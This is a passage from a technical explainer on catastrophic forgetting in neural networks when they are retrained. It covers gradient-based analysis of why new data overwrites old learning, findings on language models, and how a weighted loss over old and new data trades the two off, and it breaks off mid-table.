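# Catastrophic forgetting when a neural network is retrained on new data, and weighted losses over old and new data as a remedy

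## What catastrophic forgetting is and when retraining causes it

Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss of performance on the data a neural network learned from earlier, caused by training it on new data. For example, an image classifier that can tell cats from dogs may no longer recognise dogs after an hour of training on trucks and buses. Large networks are expensive to train, and their owners often train them again to add a language, cover a new product line or fix a mistake that users have reported. The usual remedy keeps some old data in training and minimises a weighted sum of the errors on the old and new data.

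### What training does

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters and written θ. The loss measures how wrong a single prediction is. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the right answer, which is near zero when that probability is high and grows as it falls. Training adjusts θ to reduce L(θ), the average loss over a dataset.

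Training does this by gradient descent. At each step the program takes a small batch of examples, works out how the loss on that batch would change if each parameter moved slightly, and moves all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it. A setting called the learning rate controls the size of the move. A training run consists of thousands or millions of these steps. Each step uses only the examples in its own batch, so a batch of trucks and buses gives no information about how the step affects the network's performance on dogs.

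Examples come from a training distribution, which describes the kinds of input that appear and how often each does. Street photographs taken by day and by night come from different distributions, even if the task is to find pedestrians in both. Engineers judge a network on examples held out of training, because a network can memorise its training examples and still do badly on new ones. To check for forgetting, they need to score the network on held-out examples from the old distribution before and after the new training.

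### The addition experiment

In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed that training a neural network on new data can severely disrupt what it learned before. Researchers already knew that new training would disturb old learning somewhat, but Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had guessed in 1986 that the disturbance would be mild, because the many small parameter changes that fit a new task might mostly cancel out in their effect on earlier tasks (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, 2024). As French describes in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (1999), McCloskey and Cohen trained a small network on the 17 sums that involve adding one (1 + 1 to 9 + 1, and 1 + 2 to 1 + 9) until it got them all right, then trained it on the 17 sums that involve adding two. Within one to five trials on the new sums, its score on the old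 ones fell from 100% to 20%. Five trials later it was 1%, and by 15 trials the network could not answer any of the old sums correctly. Its performance on 1 + 2 and 2 + 1 also got worse at first, even though those sums were in both sets.

McCloskey and Cohen called the effect catastrophic because people forget far more gradually. In a 1959 experiment by Barnes and Underwood, volunteers who learned one list of word pairs and then a conflicting one slowly forgot the first list, whereas a network trained on a similar task lost it almost at once. Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, tested other networks on standard memory tasks and found the same rapid loss of well-learned material. The networks also often became worse at telling items they had studied from items they had not. Van de Ven and colleagues point out that the same network can learn both tasks if the trainer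 interleaves them, so the damage comes from the order of training, not from a lack of room in the network. They add that later work found the problem in modern deep networks too.

### Three ways to retrain

When new data arrives for a trained network already in use, its owner can train on the new data alone, starting from the existing parameters. This takes the least computation but carries the greatest risk of forgetting. For language models, this is often done by fine-tuning, usually on a smaller and narrower dataset than the original one, or by continued pretraining, which uses a large body of raw text from a new domain or language. The owner can instead continue training the existing network on old and new data together. The DAgger algorithm for teaching robots by demonstration also pools all the data collected so far. A third option is to train a new network from scratch on all the data.

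Van de Ven and colleagues say that updating a network quickly on the new data alone does not work, because the network adapts too strongly to it. They report that continuing to train on both old and new data often gives disappointing results as well, and that companies therefore tend to retrain from scratch at intervals, despite the cost. A network trained from scratch has no earlier learning to overwrite, but it can still do worse than its predecessor on the old data if that data makes up too small a part of the mixture.

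The severity of forgetting in current practice varies a good deal from case to case. French describes work by McRae and Hetherington in which forgetting disappeared when a network had first trained on a random sample from a highly regular domain, since later examples then resembled what it already knew. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen2.5, a family of general language models, with versions that had gone through continued pretraining on code. Across four model sizes, between 6.4% and 8.0% of test questions went from right to wrong, after a correction for lucky guesses. For a version specialised in mathematics, the figure was 12.9%. These losses are much smaller than in the addition experiment. However, the models' developers chose the data mixture, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training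 on new data alone.

The simplest way to pool old and new data is to join the two datasets and draw examples uniformly. This is called size-proportional pooling, and it gives each dataset an influence equal to its share of the examples. If 1,000 old examples join 99,000 new ones, the old data accounts for 1% of the objective. The network can then lose a lot of accuracy on the old data, gain slightly on the new, and still reduce the total loss. Conversely, 500 corrected mistakes added to several million old examples will barely affect the objective.

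*Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) compared weighting by size with equal weighting on two datasets, scientific papers and Wikipedia. Weighting by size favoured whichever dataset was larger. When there was about five times as much text from scientific papers as from Wikipedia, weighting by size gave a loss 0.12 lower on the papers but 0.03 higher on Wikipedia, so the small dataset lost less than the large one gained. When Wikipedia was the larger dataset, weighting by size favoured it instead. In a robotics experiment in *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets* (2025), the underrepresented data fared worse. One behaviour needed for a task that involved opening something had few demonstrations, and the trained policy did not learn it adequately and performed another behaviour instead. Both experiments trained on unbalanced mixtures rather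 than retraining a finished network, so they are evidence about the risk of giving some data a small share of training, but not direct evidence about forgetting.

### The mixed loss

The obvious repair is to set each dataset's influence by choice instead of leaving it to the number of examples. Let L_old be the average loss on the old data and L_new the average loss on the new. The mixed loss is

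L_mix(θ) = (1 − w) × L_new(θ) + w × L_old(θ)

where w, the old-data weight, lies between 0 and 1. At w = 0 the network trains on the new data alone, and at w = 1 it ignores the new data. At w = 0.5 the two averages count the same, whatever the sizes of the datasets. In the example with 1,000 old and 99,000 new examples, size-proportional pooling amounts to w = 0.01. Raising w to 0.5 makes each old example count 99 times as much as each new one.

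Replay means training again on old data, or on a substitute for it, while learning new data. Researchers write the objective in several ways. Van de Ven and colleagues add the loss on the replayed data to the loss on the current data, "possibly with some weighting applied". With a multiplier λ on the old data, that objective is L_new + λL_old. Dividing it by 1 + λ doesn't change the best parameters and gives coefficients of 1/(1 + λ) on the new loss and λ/(1 + λ) on the old loss, so w = λ/(1 + λ). A plain sum, with λ = 1, therefore means w = 0.5. Others put a weight α on the new data, so a larger α gives the old data less relative weight.

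| Objective as written | Old-data weight w | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L_new + λL_old | λ/(1 + λ) | λ = 4 gives w = 0.8 |
| αL_new + (1 − α)L_old | 1 − α | α = 0.8 gives w = 0.2 |
| Average over the pooled data | n_old/(n_old + n_new) | 1,000 old and 99,000 new give w = 0.01 |

Under plain gradient descent with the same learning rate, L_new + λL_old produces steps 1 + λ times as large as the mixed loss does, so two experiments with the same w may still move the parameters by different amounts at each step. The conversion formula assumes that each L is an average over its own dataset. Someone who sums the losses in a batch with unequal numbers of old and new examples has already weighted the two datasets unequally, before applying any λ.

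### Measuring what a network has lost

The most direct measure of forgetting is the increase in loss on held-out old data, L_old, from before retraining to after. The drop in accuracy is easier to interpret, but it misses declines in confidence that leave the answer correct. For example, if the probability a network assigns to the right answer to a yes-or-no question falls from 0.9 to 0.55, accuracy doesn't change, but the loss on that question rises from 0.11 to 0.60.

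Another approach is to measure how much the network's predictions have changed, whether or not they are correct. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which quantifies how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when the two are identical. For the question above, the divergence of the new prediction from the old one is about 0.29. Calculating it doesn't require correct answers, so it can be used when the old data has no labels. However, it doesn't distinguish improvements from losses. If the probability of the right answer had risen from 0.55 to 0.9, the divergence would have been larger, about 0.41, even though the prediction would have improved.

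Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue in *Forgetting Is Everywhere* that most existing measures conflate the loss of old knowledge with backward transfer, where training on new data improves performance on old tasks. They instead let a network make predictions, train it on those predictions as though they were true, and check whether its average behaviour shifts. The predictions contain nothing new to the network, so any shift counts as lost information. They prove that an exact Bayesian learner, which updates its beliefs strictly by the rules of probability, never shifts. Networks trained by gradient descent do, even when the data distribution stays the same, and in one experiment the shift jumped when the task changed. They also found that training was most efficient with a moderate amount of forgetting, so zero on their scale is not a sensible target. The loss on held-out old data is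 more useful for choosing w, because it estimates the term that w multiplies.

Averages can hide forgetting, whatever the measure. In an extreme two-task case given by Van de Ven and colleagues, a network that scores 0% on the old task and 100% on the new one has the same average as a network that scores the reverse. Reporting the tasks separately reveals this difference, but it doesn't reveal gains and losses that cancel within the old data. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) illustrates this with two updates to the same model that have identical average forgetting. The first update breaks 1 of 10 items, while the second breaks 3 of 10 but fixes two more previously wrong items than the first.

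An item that goes from right to wrong is called a negative flip. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, collected examples from successive releases of language models. In one, Qwen2.5 named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, and its successor named the howler monkey. The flips were not limited to the questions on which the older model had been least sure. According to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), negative flips in image classifiers are most likely when an update adds new categories. Published rates use different denominators. Sheng and Lu divide by the items the old model got right, whereas Harmon and colleagues divide by all items. If 60 of 100 answers were right and 6 of those became wrong, the rate is 10% by the first definition and 6% by the second.

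Harmon and colleagues found that gains and losses nearly cancelled out between the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and its coding version. The average score on logic questions, corrected for guessing, went from 52.5% to 51.9%, even though 9.5% of the questions went from right to wrong and 9.7% from wrong to right. Such a swap may be harmless on a reasoning test, but they argue that knowing one American president does not make up for forgetting another.

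Some flips are due to luck, particularly on multiple-choice tests, where a model can guess right before retraining and wrong after it. Harmon and colleagues estimate how many flips guessing alone would produce and subtract them. With four options and a score of 70% both before and after, the estimate is 3% of the questions. The correction assumes that a model that doesn't know the answer is equally likely to pick any option, and that its guesses before and after are independent.

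Measured forgetting also depends on how the questions are asked. When Harmon and colleagues questioned the coding models in a chat format, forgetting looked severe. Much of it came from models surrounding their answers with program code, which made the answers hard to find. The same models showed much less forgetting when the prompt included a few worked examples.

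## How training on new data overwrites what a network learned before

Each parameter in a neural network affects many predictions, so a training step that improves predictions on new data usually changes predictions on old data too. For a single small step, calculus gives the size of that change.

### One update step

The gradient of the new loss, written g_new, is a list with one number per parameter: how fast L_new rises as that parameter increases. A step of gradient descent on new data alone moves the parameters from θ to θ − ηg_new, where η is the learning rate. A Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its slope and curvature there, gives the effect on the old loss:

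change in L_old ≈ −η g_old·g_new + ½η² g_newᵀ H_old g_new

The slope term, −η g_old·g_new, contains the dot product of the two gradients, which multiplies them parameter by parameter and adds up the results. If the total is positive, the step that lowers the new loss also lowers the old one, but if it is negative, the gradients conflict and the old loss rises.

The curvature term, ½η² g_newᵀ H_old g_new, depends on how sharply the old loss curves in the direction of the step. H_old, the Hessian of the old loss, is a matrix of how quickly each entry of g_old changes as each parameter changes. The term is zero if the old loss has no curvature in the direction of the step, and it can't be negative at a minimum of the old loss.

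A network that has finished training on the old data sits close to a minimum of the old loss, where g_old is nearly zero and the slope term almost vanishes, as Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*. The first step on new data therefore does little harm, because only the curvature term is left and it shrinks with the square of the learning rate. But that step moves the network away from the minimum, so g_old is no longer zero, and a move along −g_old would reduce the old loss. If the batch contained old data, the next step would include this correction, which would grow as the old predictions got worse. With new data alone, the program never computes g_old, so no part of the update opposes the rise in the old loss.

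### A model with two parameters

A linear model illustrates this process. It predicts θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ for an input x = (x₁, x₂), and its loss on a point is half the squared error. With θ = (1, 0), it fits the old point x = (1, 0), y = 1 exactly. Training then continues only on the new point x = (1, 1), y = 0, with a learning rate of 0.1.

| Steps on the new point | θ | Prediction on the new point (target 0) | Prediction on the old point (target 1) | Old loss |
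| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | (0.9, −0.1) | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.005 |
| 2 | (0.82, −0.18) | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.0162 |
| At convergence | (0.5, −0.5) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 |

In the first step g_old is zero, and the rise of 0.005 comes entirely from curvature. In the second step the curvature term adds 0.0032 and the slope term adds 0.008, so conflict between the gradients already accounts for most of the damage. (The expansion is exact here, because the loss is quadratic.)

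The model ends at (0.5, −0.5) and predicts 0.5 on the old point. The forgetting was avoidable because any parameters that add up to zero fit the new point, and one such pair, (1, −1), fits both points. However, every gradient on the new point is a multiple of (1, 1), so training can only move the parameters along one diagonal line, and it stops where that line meets the solutions for the new point. That endpoint is 0.71 away from the start, while (1, −1) is 1 away. Adding the old point to training would take the model to (1, −1) instead.

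In *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) use the fact that, in a linear model with more parameters than data, gradient descent run to convergence ends at the solution of the new task nearest to its starting point. The old task influences the result only through that starting point.

How much the model forgets then depends on the angle between the inputs of the two tasks. Evron and colleagues prove that, if some set of parameters fits both tasks, forgetting is zero for every possible labelling only when all the angles between the tasks' inputs are 0° or 90°. In the example, a new point at (0, 1) would be at right angles to the old one, so training on it would change only θ₂ and leave the old prediction at 1. The angle between (1, 0) and (1, 1) is 45°, the worst case in Evron and colleagues' bound for two tasks learned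 once each. They also construct long sequences of tasks after which a model has lost almost everything it learned earlier, even though a single model could fit all of them.

Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues (2024), in *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting*, likewise found that in linear models with far more parameters than they need, forgetting was greatest when the tasks were moderately similar. But in models with barely enough parameters, forgetting fell steadily as the tasks became more similar.

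### Slope and curvature in real networks

If the old loss is at its minimum, the expansion also limits how much a whole training run can raise it. Mirzadeh and colleagues bound the increase by ½λ_max‖Δθ‖², where ‖Δθ‖ is the distance the parameters travel and λ_max is the largest curvature of the old loss in any direction. They tested this on images of handwritten digits, with the pixels shuffled differently for each new task. Training settings that lead to flatter minima, such as dropout (randomly switching off units during training), cut forgetting by about three quarters when used only on the old task and by about a third when used only on the new one.

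In *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that nearly 10% of the new-task update lay along the 0.06% of directions in which the old loss was most sharply curved. This alignment made forgetting about a thousand times worse than it would have been after a random change of the same size. Mirzadeh and colleagues had expected the bound on forgetting to be loose, because a network has so many parameters and so few directions of high curvature that an update from an unrelated task should mostly miss those directions. The alignment appeared even when the old task was classifying images and the new one was judging the sentiment of text, so similar data cannot be the whole explanation.

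Peng and colleagues trace the overlap between the new loss's gradient and the old loss's high-curvature directions to the trained network itself. After training on the old task, the weight matrices pass most of the signal through a few directions. The curvature of the old loss and the gradient of the new loss both depend on those matrices, so both concentrate in the same few directions. Their proof covers deep linear networks, which are stacks of matrices with nothing nonlinear between them. The effect appears with one hidden layer and grows with depth. In their experiments on real networks, the curvature term tracked the early rise in the old loss, while the slope term captured little of it and sometimes predicted that the old loss would fall.

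Evidence from language models suggests a larger role for the slope term. In *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested five models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on questions from four test sets. They trained each model on the questions it got wrong, then retested it on the ones it had got right. Among the previously correct questions whose gradients conflicted with those of the new training data, they compared the third with the strongest conflict to the third with the weakest. On MMLU, a broad exam-style test, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model got 48.9% of the strongest-conflict questions wrong after training, compared with 1.4% of the weakest-conflict questions. The strong-conflict group did worse in all 20 combinations of model and test set, though in one the rates were close, at 12.6% and 11.1%.

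Because g_old·g_new is a sum over parameters, Yang and colleagues could also see which parameters caused the forgetting. In the same model on MMLU, 47.7% of the parameters moved in a direction that helped the old questions and 52.3% in a direction that hurt them. The helpful moves offset only about 37% of the harm. Hinton guessed in 1986 that small changes would mostly cancel out, but here they cancelled only partly. When Yang and colleagues froze the harmful parameters, the share of old questions the model lost fell from 21.4% to zero, and the model learned just as many new ones. However, they needed the old data to compute the gradients that identified those parameters.

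The two sets of results are compatible if the slope term matters mainly when the old task is not at a minimum. A language model has never trained to convergence on a set of exam questions, and the gradient for an individual question can be large even where the average gradient is zero. In *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, Kwapong (2026) tested whether the slope term depends on this, using small image classifiers trained on pairs of two-class tasks. In three setups, the networks learned the old task to at least 97% accuracy on average. When training on the new task began, the gradient of the old loss was 2–7% as large as that of the new loss, and curvature accounted for 65–90% of the early damage. In a fourth setup, a small network reached 78% accuracy on the old task, and the old gradient was 38–94% as large as the new one. In the version of that setup where forgetting was gradual,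 slope accounted for 57% of the damage.

### Why new data alone drives out old behaviour

The expansion describes individual training steps, but the end point of training depends on the loss. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) studies this dependence in a generative model, which assigns probabilities to possible outputs. The model mixes an old component, which describes the old data and has share β, with a new component, which describes the new data and has share 1 − β. The paper assumes that both components are already perfect, so β is the only thing left to learn.

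Suppose that the two components never produce the same outputs. The model then gives a new example a probability of 1 − β times whatever the new component gives it. Taking the negative logarithm and averaging over new data, the loss contains the term

log 1/(1 − β)

which is 0.69 at β = 0.5, 0.11 at β = 0.1 and zero at β = 0. Any probability reserved for old outputs is probability that the new examples don't get, so the loss falls whenever β falls. The theorem covers components that overlap too. As long as the two distributions differ at all, the loss rises steadily with β, its only minimum is at β = 0, and gradient descent in arbitrarily small steps drives β towards zero.

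The update compares β, the weight on the old component, with the average probability the model assigns to a new example having come from that component. On new data that average is always below β, so training on new data alone keeps lowering β, though the updates get smaller as β shrinks. For two bell curves with equal weight whose centres are six standard deviations apart, the average is at most 0.006, while β is 0.5. If a fraction λ of the training data is old, the best β is λ.

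The old component stays perfect throughout training, but the model stops using it. The theorem thus shows that forgetting can happen even when the network has enough room and its stored knowledge is undamaged. It relies on heavy simplification, with a single β for every output and training run to its limit. A language model responds to a prompt, so it could in principle keep its old behaviour on old kinds of prompt while changing on new ones. How much it forgets then depends on how far the changes carry over from new kinds of prompt to old ones.

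### Where language models forget

In language models, a similar pressure acts on individual tokens, the words or pieces of words that the model reads and writes. The model's last matrix, the output embeddings, has one row for each token. To predict the next token, the model multiplies each row by a vector h that represents the context and converts the resulting scores into probabilities. The gradient for a row is (p − 1)h if its token is the correct one and ph if it isn't, where p is the probability the model gave that token. A token that never appears in the new data is never correct, so every training step pushes its score down.

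These pushes are usually tiny because p is, so plain gradient descent would move the row very little. But most language models are trained with Adam, an optimiser that divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the size of its gradients. A small gradient that always points the same way therefore produces a step of nearly full size.

Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, argue that much of the forgetting in continued pretraining happens here. They trained six open models with 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 40 million tokens of Korean text, without any old data, and measured how much the loss rose on English text and code. They then grouped the parameters by location (input embeddings, output embeddings and the body of the network between them) and by typical gradient size, and repeated the training with one group frozen at a time. If freezing a group reduces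 forgetting, changes to that group were necessary for some of it.

Freezing the output embeddings with the smallest gradients removed 31–51% of the forgetting in five of the six models, and the models learned Korean as well as they did without freezing or slightly better. Freezing the corresponding input embeddings changed forgetting by at most 1.5%. Freezing an equal number of parameters in the body removed between 0.4% and 12.3%, so the effect isn't merely due to freezing more parameters. The sixth and smallest model collapsed at the learning rate chosen for it but showed the same pattern at a lower one. The models learned Korean mostly in parts of the body with larger gradients, where freezing reduced the gain on Korean by 9–41%.

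Where forgetting occurs in the network depends on the new data. When Han and colleagues fine-tuned three models on Alpaca, a set of English instructions, the data added no new vocabulary, and freezing the output embeddings removed only 0.3–11.6% of the forgetting. Freezing the multilayer perceptrons in the body, which process each position separately, removed 28–45%, but reduced what the models learned by up to 15%. With a Korean version of the instructions, damage to the output embeddings mattered again.

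This makes it possible to estimate the risk of forgetting before any training by counting tokens. Han and colleagues calculate what share of the tokens in text from the old domains appear fewer than 1,000 times in the new data. For the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the share was 34% with mathematics as the new data, 56% with code and 63% with Korean. The loss on old data rose by 0.043, 0.080 and 0.657 respectively. A rise of 0.657 means that the typical probability of the correct token fell by almost half. The ranking was the same in the two other models they tested, but three kinds of new data per model is a small test. The counts also did not reliably predict which of two different models would forget more.

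Adam adds a small constant, normally 0.00000001, to the number it divides by. To reduce the drift, Han and colleagues raised this constant to 0.0001 for the output embeddings alone. This shrinks every step for those embeddings, but far more for rows with very small gradients. In seven models with up to 12 billion parameters, the change removed 39–68% of the forgetting on Korean without reducing what the models learned. Much of the forgetting remained, so drifting output embeddings are only one of several causes. Trying to undo the drift after training recovered less than 5%, apparently because the rest of the network had already adjusted to the changed embeddings.

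### Hidden knowledge and erased knowledge

A wrong answer after retraining does not prove that the network has lost the fact. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026), Palit, Draye and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on invented biographies. They split the possible answers for attributes such as home town into two halves, one for people in group A and the other for people in group B. They then trained the network only on new people, whose answers all came from B's half.

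Recall of group A collapsed before the network had learned the new facts. It then partly recovered, although A never reappeared in training, and later declined slowly. When the new people had answers from both halves, recall of both old groups declined slowly without collapsing.

The collapse came from a shift that all the old facts shared. At first, the network could reduce the new loss fastest by favoring every answer in B's half, whoever the question was about. Its representations of the old people moved together in that direction, so the answers for A scored below those for B, although the differences between individual people survived. Once the network had learned the new facts one by one, the shared shift began to interfere with the correct answers, and training reversed it. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the shift, the collapse disappeared, leaving only the slow decline, which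 came from small changes specific to each fact that kept accumulating.

The same collapse occurred in OLMo 2 1B, an open language model trained on ordinary text. Its old facts partly recovered when the new data described invented people with random attributes, but not when the new data was about real products and their makers. A product's type helps predict its maker, so the shared shift stayed useful and training did not undo it. Removing a single direction from the update to each weight matrix still restored most of the old facts.

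New data alone can therefore restore some of the old performance temporarily, but only as a side effect of learning the new facts. A test taken a few hundred steps into retraining may overstate how much the network permanently forgets. A higher learning rate made the collapse deeper. The recovery is hard to reconcile with Han and colleagues' failure to repair their models afterwards, but the two groups edited different parts of the network, and Palit and colleagues measured recall of individual facts instead of the loss on ordinary text.

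### Predicting forgetting before it happens

Without the old data, an engineer cannot retest the network on the old task and needs another way to estimate forgetting. The oldest such method comes from elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which estimates how important each parameter was to the old task and penalises changes to the important ones. The size of the penalty can also be used to predict how much the network will forget.

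Kwapong compared it with a quantity called the Lie bracket, which measures how much the order of two training steps matters. After one step on the old task and one on the new, the parameters differ from those reached in the opposite order by about η² times

H_new g_old − H_old g_new

For a well-learned old task, g_old is close to zero and the bracket is roughly −H_old g_new, the rate at which a step on the new data creates a slope in the old loss. In the two-parameter example, H_old g_new is (1, 0), and one step with a learning rate of 0.1 gave the old loss a gradient of (−0.1, 0). Kwapong computed the bracket from a small summary saved at the end of the old training, containing the old gradient and the 20 directions of highest curvature. The forecast used only the first 20 of roughly 370 to 470 steps on the new task.

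Which measure better predicted forgetting depended on how fast the network forgot. When each task had its own outputs, forgetting was slow, and accuracy on the old task fell by about one percentage point on average in the three well-learned setups. Kwapong ranked 100 runs in each setup by predicted and actual damage. The correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means they are identical, was 0.70 to 0.81 for the bracket and 0.33 to 0.58 for the EWC penalty. When all tasks shared the same two outputs, forgetting was fast. The average drop in accuracy was between 19 and 35 points, and in one run the network learned the new task within tens of steps while accuracy on the old task fell from 99% to about 16%. Here the EWC penalty's correlation was 0.59 to 0.84, and the bracket did clearly worse in two setups and about the same in the third. The saved summary describes the old loss near the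 old parameters, and when forgetting is fast, the network quickly moves too far from them for the summary to apply.

The bracket failed on the half-learned task, with a correlation of −0.12 under slow forgetting, because much of the damage there came from the slope of the old loss. In sequences of five tasks, it still beat the EWC penalty on two of three datasets when forgetting was slow, but its advantage depended on how recent the summary was. Slow forgetting needs a warning more because it is harder to notice, but the losses in these experiments were small. The networks were also small and trained with plain gradient descent, whereas language models normally use Adam.

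Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank*, derive a formula that gives, before training on new data begins, how much each of the network's predictions on old data will change. The formula is exact when only a final linear layer is trained and approximate when the whole network is. According to the formula, forgetting is concentrated in a few directions of the network's output.

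Approximations that hold for small parameter changes can break down over a full fine-tuning run. In *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, Su and Zhang (2026) studied language models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. For individual facts, they tracked the margin, which is the gap in log-probability between the right answer and the best wrong one. A linear approximation predicted how small parameter changes would alter the margins, with correlations of 0.974 to 0.998. But they also preregistered five predictions of forgetting based on this approximation, and all five failed. In the smallest model, forgetting a fact took a parameter change about 18 times larger than any on which they had checked the approximation.

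They had more success with a weaker forecast, an upper limit on the probability that a run will make the model forget a given fact. The limit covers only facts whose sensitivity to parameter changes shifts less during the run than their margins allow. It held in all 112 combinations of model, data, learning rate and random seed that they tested. A simpler version that ignored the shift in sensitivity covered most facts but failed in 14 of those combinations.

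## What a weighted loss over old and new data does

An engineer who still has some old data can put the missing correction back into every update. A step on the mixed loss follows (1 − w) × g_new + w × g_old, and training settles at the balance point, where the two parts cancel:

(1 − w) × g_new = −w × g_old

For any w strictly between 0 and 1, this equation holds only if both gradients are zero, in which case the same parameters suit both datasets, or if the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, in which case w determines the compromise between the two datasets.

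### When one network can fit both datasets

In the two-parameter linear model, the old point (1, 0) has target 1 and the new point (1, 1) has target 0. The mixed loss is

½(1 − w)(θ₁ + θ₂)² + ½w(θ₁ − 1)²

Neither square can be negative, and both are zero only at (1, −1). That point minimizes the weighted loss for every w between 0 and 1, so weights of 0.001 and 0.9 lead to the same model if training runs long enough.

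The weight does change the speed of training. Suppose the model starts at (1, 0) with a learning rate of 0.1, as before. With w = 0.5, the prediction on the old point falls from 1 to about 0.72 in the first 16 steps and then climbs back, with the remaining error halving about every 36 steps. With w = 0.05, the prediction falls to 0.53 by step 21, almost as low as it would without any old data, and the error then takes about 280 steps to halve. After 100 steps, the prediction on the old point is 0.93 with the larger weight and 0.61 with the smaller one. An engineer who stopped training at that point might conclude that the two datasets conflict, although the model can fit both perfectly.

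### When the datasets conflict

A single parameter θ is enough to show a real conflict. Let the old loss be ½h_oθ², which is lowest at θ = 0, and the new loss ½(θ − 1)², which is lowest at θ = 1. The number h_o is the curvature of the old loss. A large h_o means that the old data determines θ sharply, and a small one means that the old loss barely changes as θ moves. The gradients are h_oθ and θ − 1, and setting their weighted sum to zero gives

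θ = (1 − w)/(wh_o + 1 − w)

The table shows the result for w = 0.05.

| Curvature of the old loss, h_o | θ at the balance point | Old loss after training on new data alone | Old loss at the balance point | New loss at the balance point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.001 |
| 19 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 2.4 | 0.125 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 50 | 1.3 | 0.35 |

When h_o is 100, a weight of 5% prevents about 97% of the forgetting. When h_o is 1, the same weight prevents only about 10%. The pull towards the old solution is proportional to wh_o, so high curvature can make up for a small weight. When h_o = (1 − w)/w, which is 19 here, the two pulls balance halfway between the solutions. The remaining old loss is largest at this curvature, because with lower curvature moving θ does less damage, and with higher curvature the old data keeps θ closer to the old solution.

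A network's parameters can move in many directions, and the old loss curves by a different amount in each. Peng and colleagues traced most of the forgetting to movement along the few directions in which the old loss curves most sharply. If the simple model is a reasonable approximation, these are the directions that a small weight on the old loss protects best, which would explain how a few per cent of old data can prevent most of the rise in the old loss.

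A small weight does little to preserve things that are rare in the old data, because h_o is an average over all the old examples. Suppose a fact appears in one old example in a thousand, with a curvature of 100 on that example and zero on the others. The average curvature is then 0.1, and at w = 0.05 the balance point is θ = 0.995, so training overwrites the fact almost completely. The average old loss rises by only 0.05, but on the examples that contain the fact it rises by nearly 50. Raising w to 0.5 would barely help, since θ would still be 0.91. Sampling or weighting the examples that contain the fact more heavily than the rest of the old data would be more effective.

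### How much of the old behaviour survives

For a model that generates outputs, the old-data weight also determines how often the old behaviour appears. In the mixture model of Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, training on new data alone drives β, the share of old outputs, to zero. Now let a fraction λ of the training examples be old. If the old and new outputs never overlap, the part of the loss that depends on β is

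−λ log β − (1 − λ) log(1 − β)

Its derivative is zero at β = λ. The proof also holds when the outputs overlap, as long as the two distributions differ. If every example counts equally, λ equals w, so a mixture with 5% old data raises the best old share from 0 to 5%. The model's old share before retraining doesn't affect this result.

A weighted loss works only if the training data includes the old examples. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan also consider training on new data alone while mixing old outputs into the model's output at a fraction λ that the engineer sets by hand. The learned share β still goes to zero, and the model keeps the old behaviour only at level λ.

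The result is different for a common form of reinforcement learning, in which the model trains on its own outputs and a penalty pulls them towards a chosen target distribution. The target determines the best share of old behaviour. Replay with suitable correction factors does not change that optimum, but it makes each batch likely to contain old behaviour. If each of 64 examples in a batch has at least a 5% chance of being old, the chance that none are old is at most 4%.

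Most language models respond to a prompt, so the share applies separately to each prompt. Suppose a prompt is r times as common in the old data as in the new, and the two datasets give different answers to it. The mixed loss is lowest when the model gives the new answer with probability

(1 − w)/(wr + 1 − w)

This is the balance-point formula with r in place of h_o. At w = 0.05, the model should give the new answer 95% of the time if the prompt is equally common in both datasets, but only 16% of the time if it is 100 times as common in the old data. If a prompt appears only in the old data, the model can keep the old answer entirely, if it has the capacity to treat the prompts differently. When a model is retrained to correct a common mistake, even a small amount of old data containing the mistake can therefore block the correction. Deleting those examples is safer than giving the whole old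 dataset a lower weight.

### The trade-off curve

Every set of parameters gives a pair of losses, L_old and L_new, which can be plotted as a point on a graph. A point is Pareto-optimal if no other network does better on one dataset without doing worse on the other (Wegel, Kovačević et al., 2025, *Learning Pareto manifolds in high dimensions*). These points form the trade-off curve, or Pareto front. An engineer can trace it from the lowest new loss to the lowest old loss by training repeatedly with different values of w.

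The balance equation gives the slope of this curve. Near the balance point, reducing the old loss by a small amount raises the new loss by w/(1 − w) times that amount. At w = 0.5 the two changes are equal. At w = 0.05, a rise of 0.001 in the new loss lowers the weighted loss only if the old loss falls by more than 0.019. The weight sets the slope at the balance point, but the network and the data determine where on the curve that slope occurs, which is one reason a weight that works well in one project may work badly in another. Wegel and colleagues point out that the curve for the training examples differs from the curve for the underlying distributions, so with few examples the best weight also depends on sampling noise.

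A weighted sum can't reach every point on some trade-off curves. Consider a choice between three networks:

| Network | Old loss | New loss | Mixed loss at w = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
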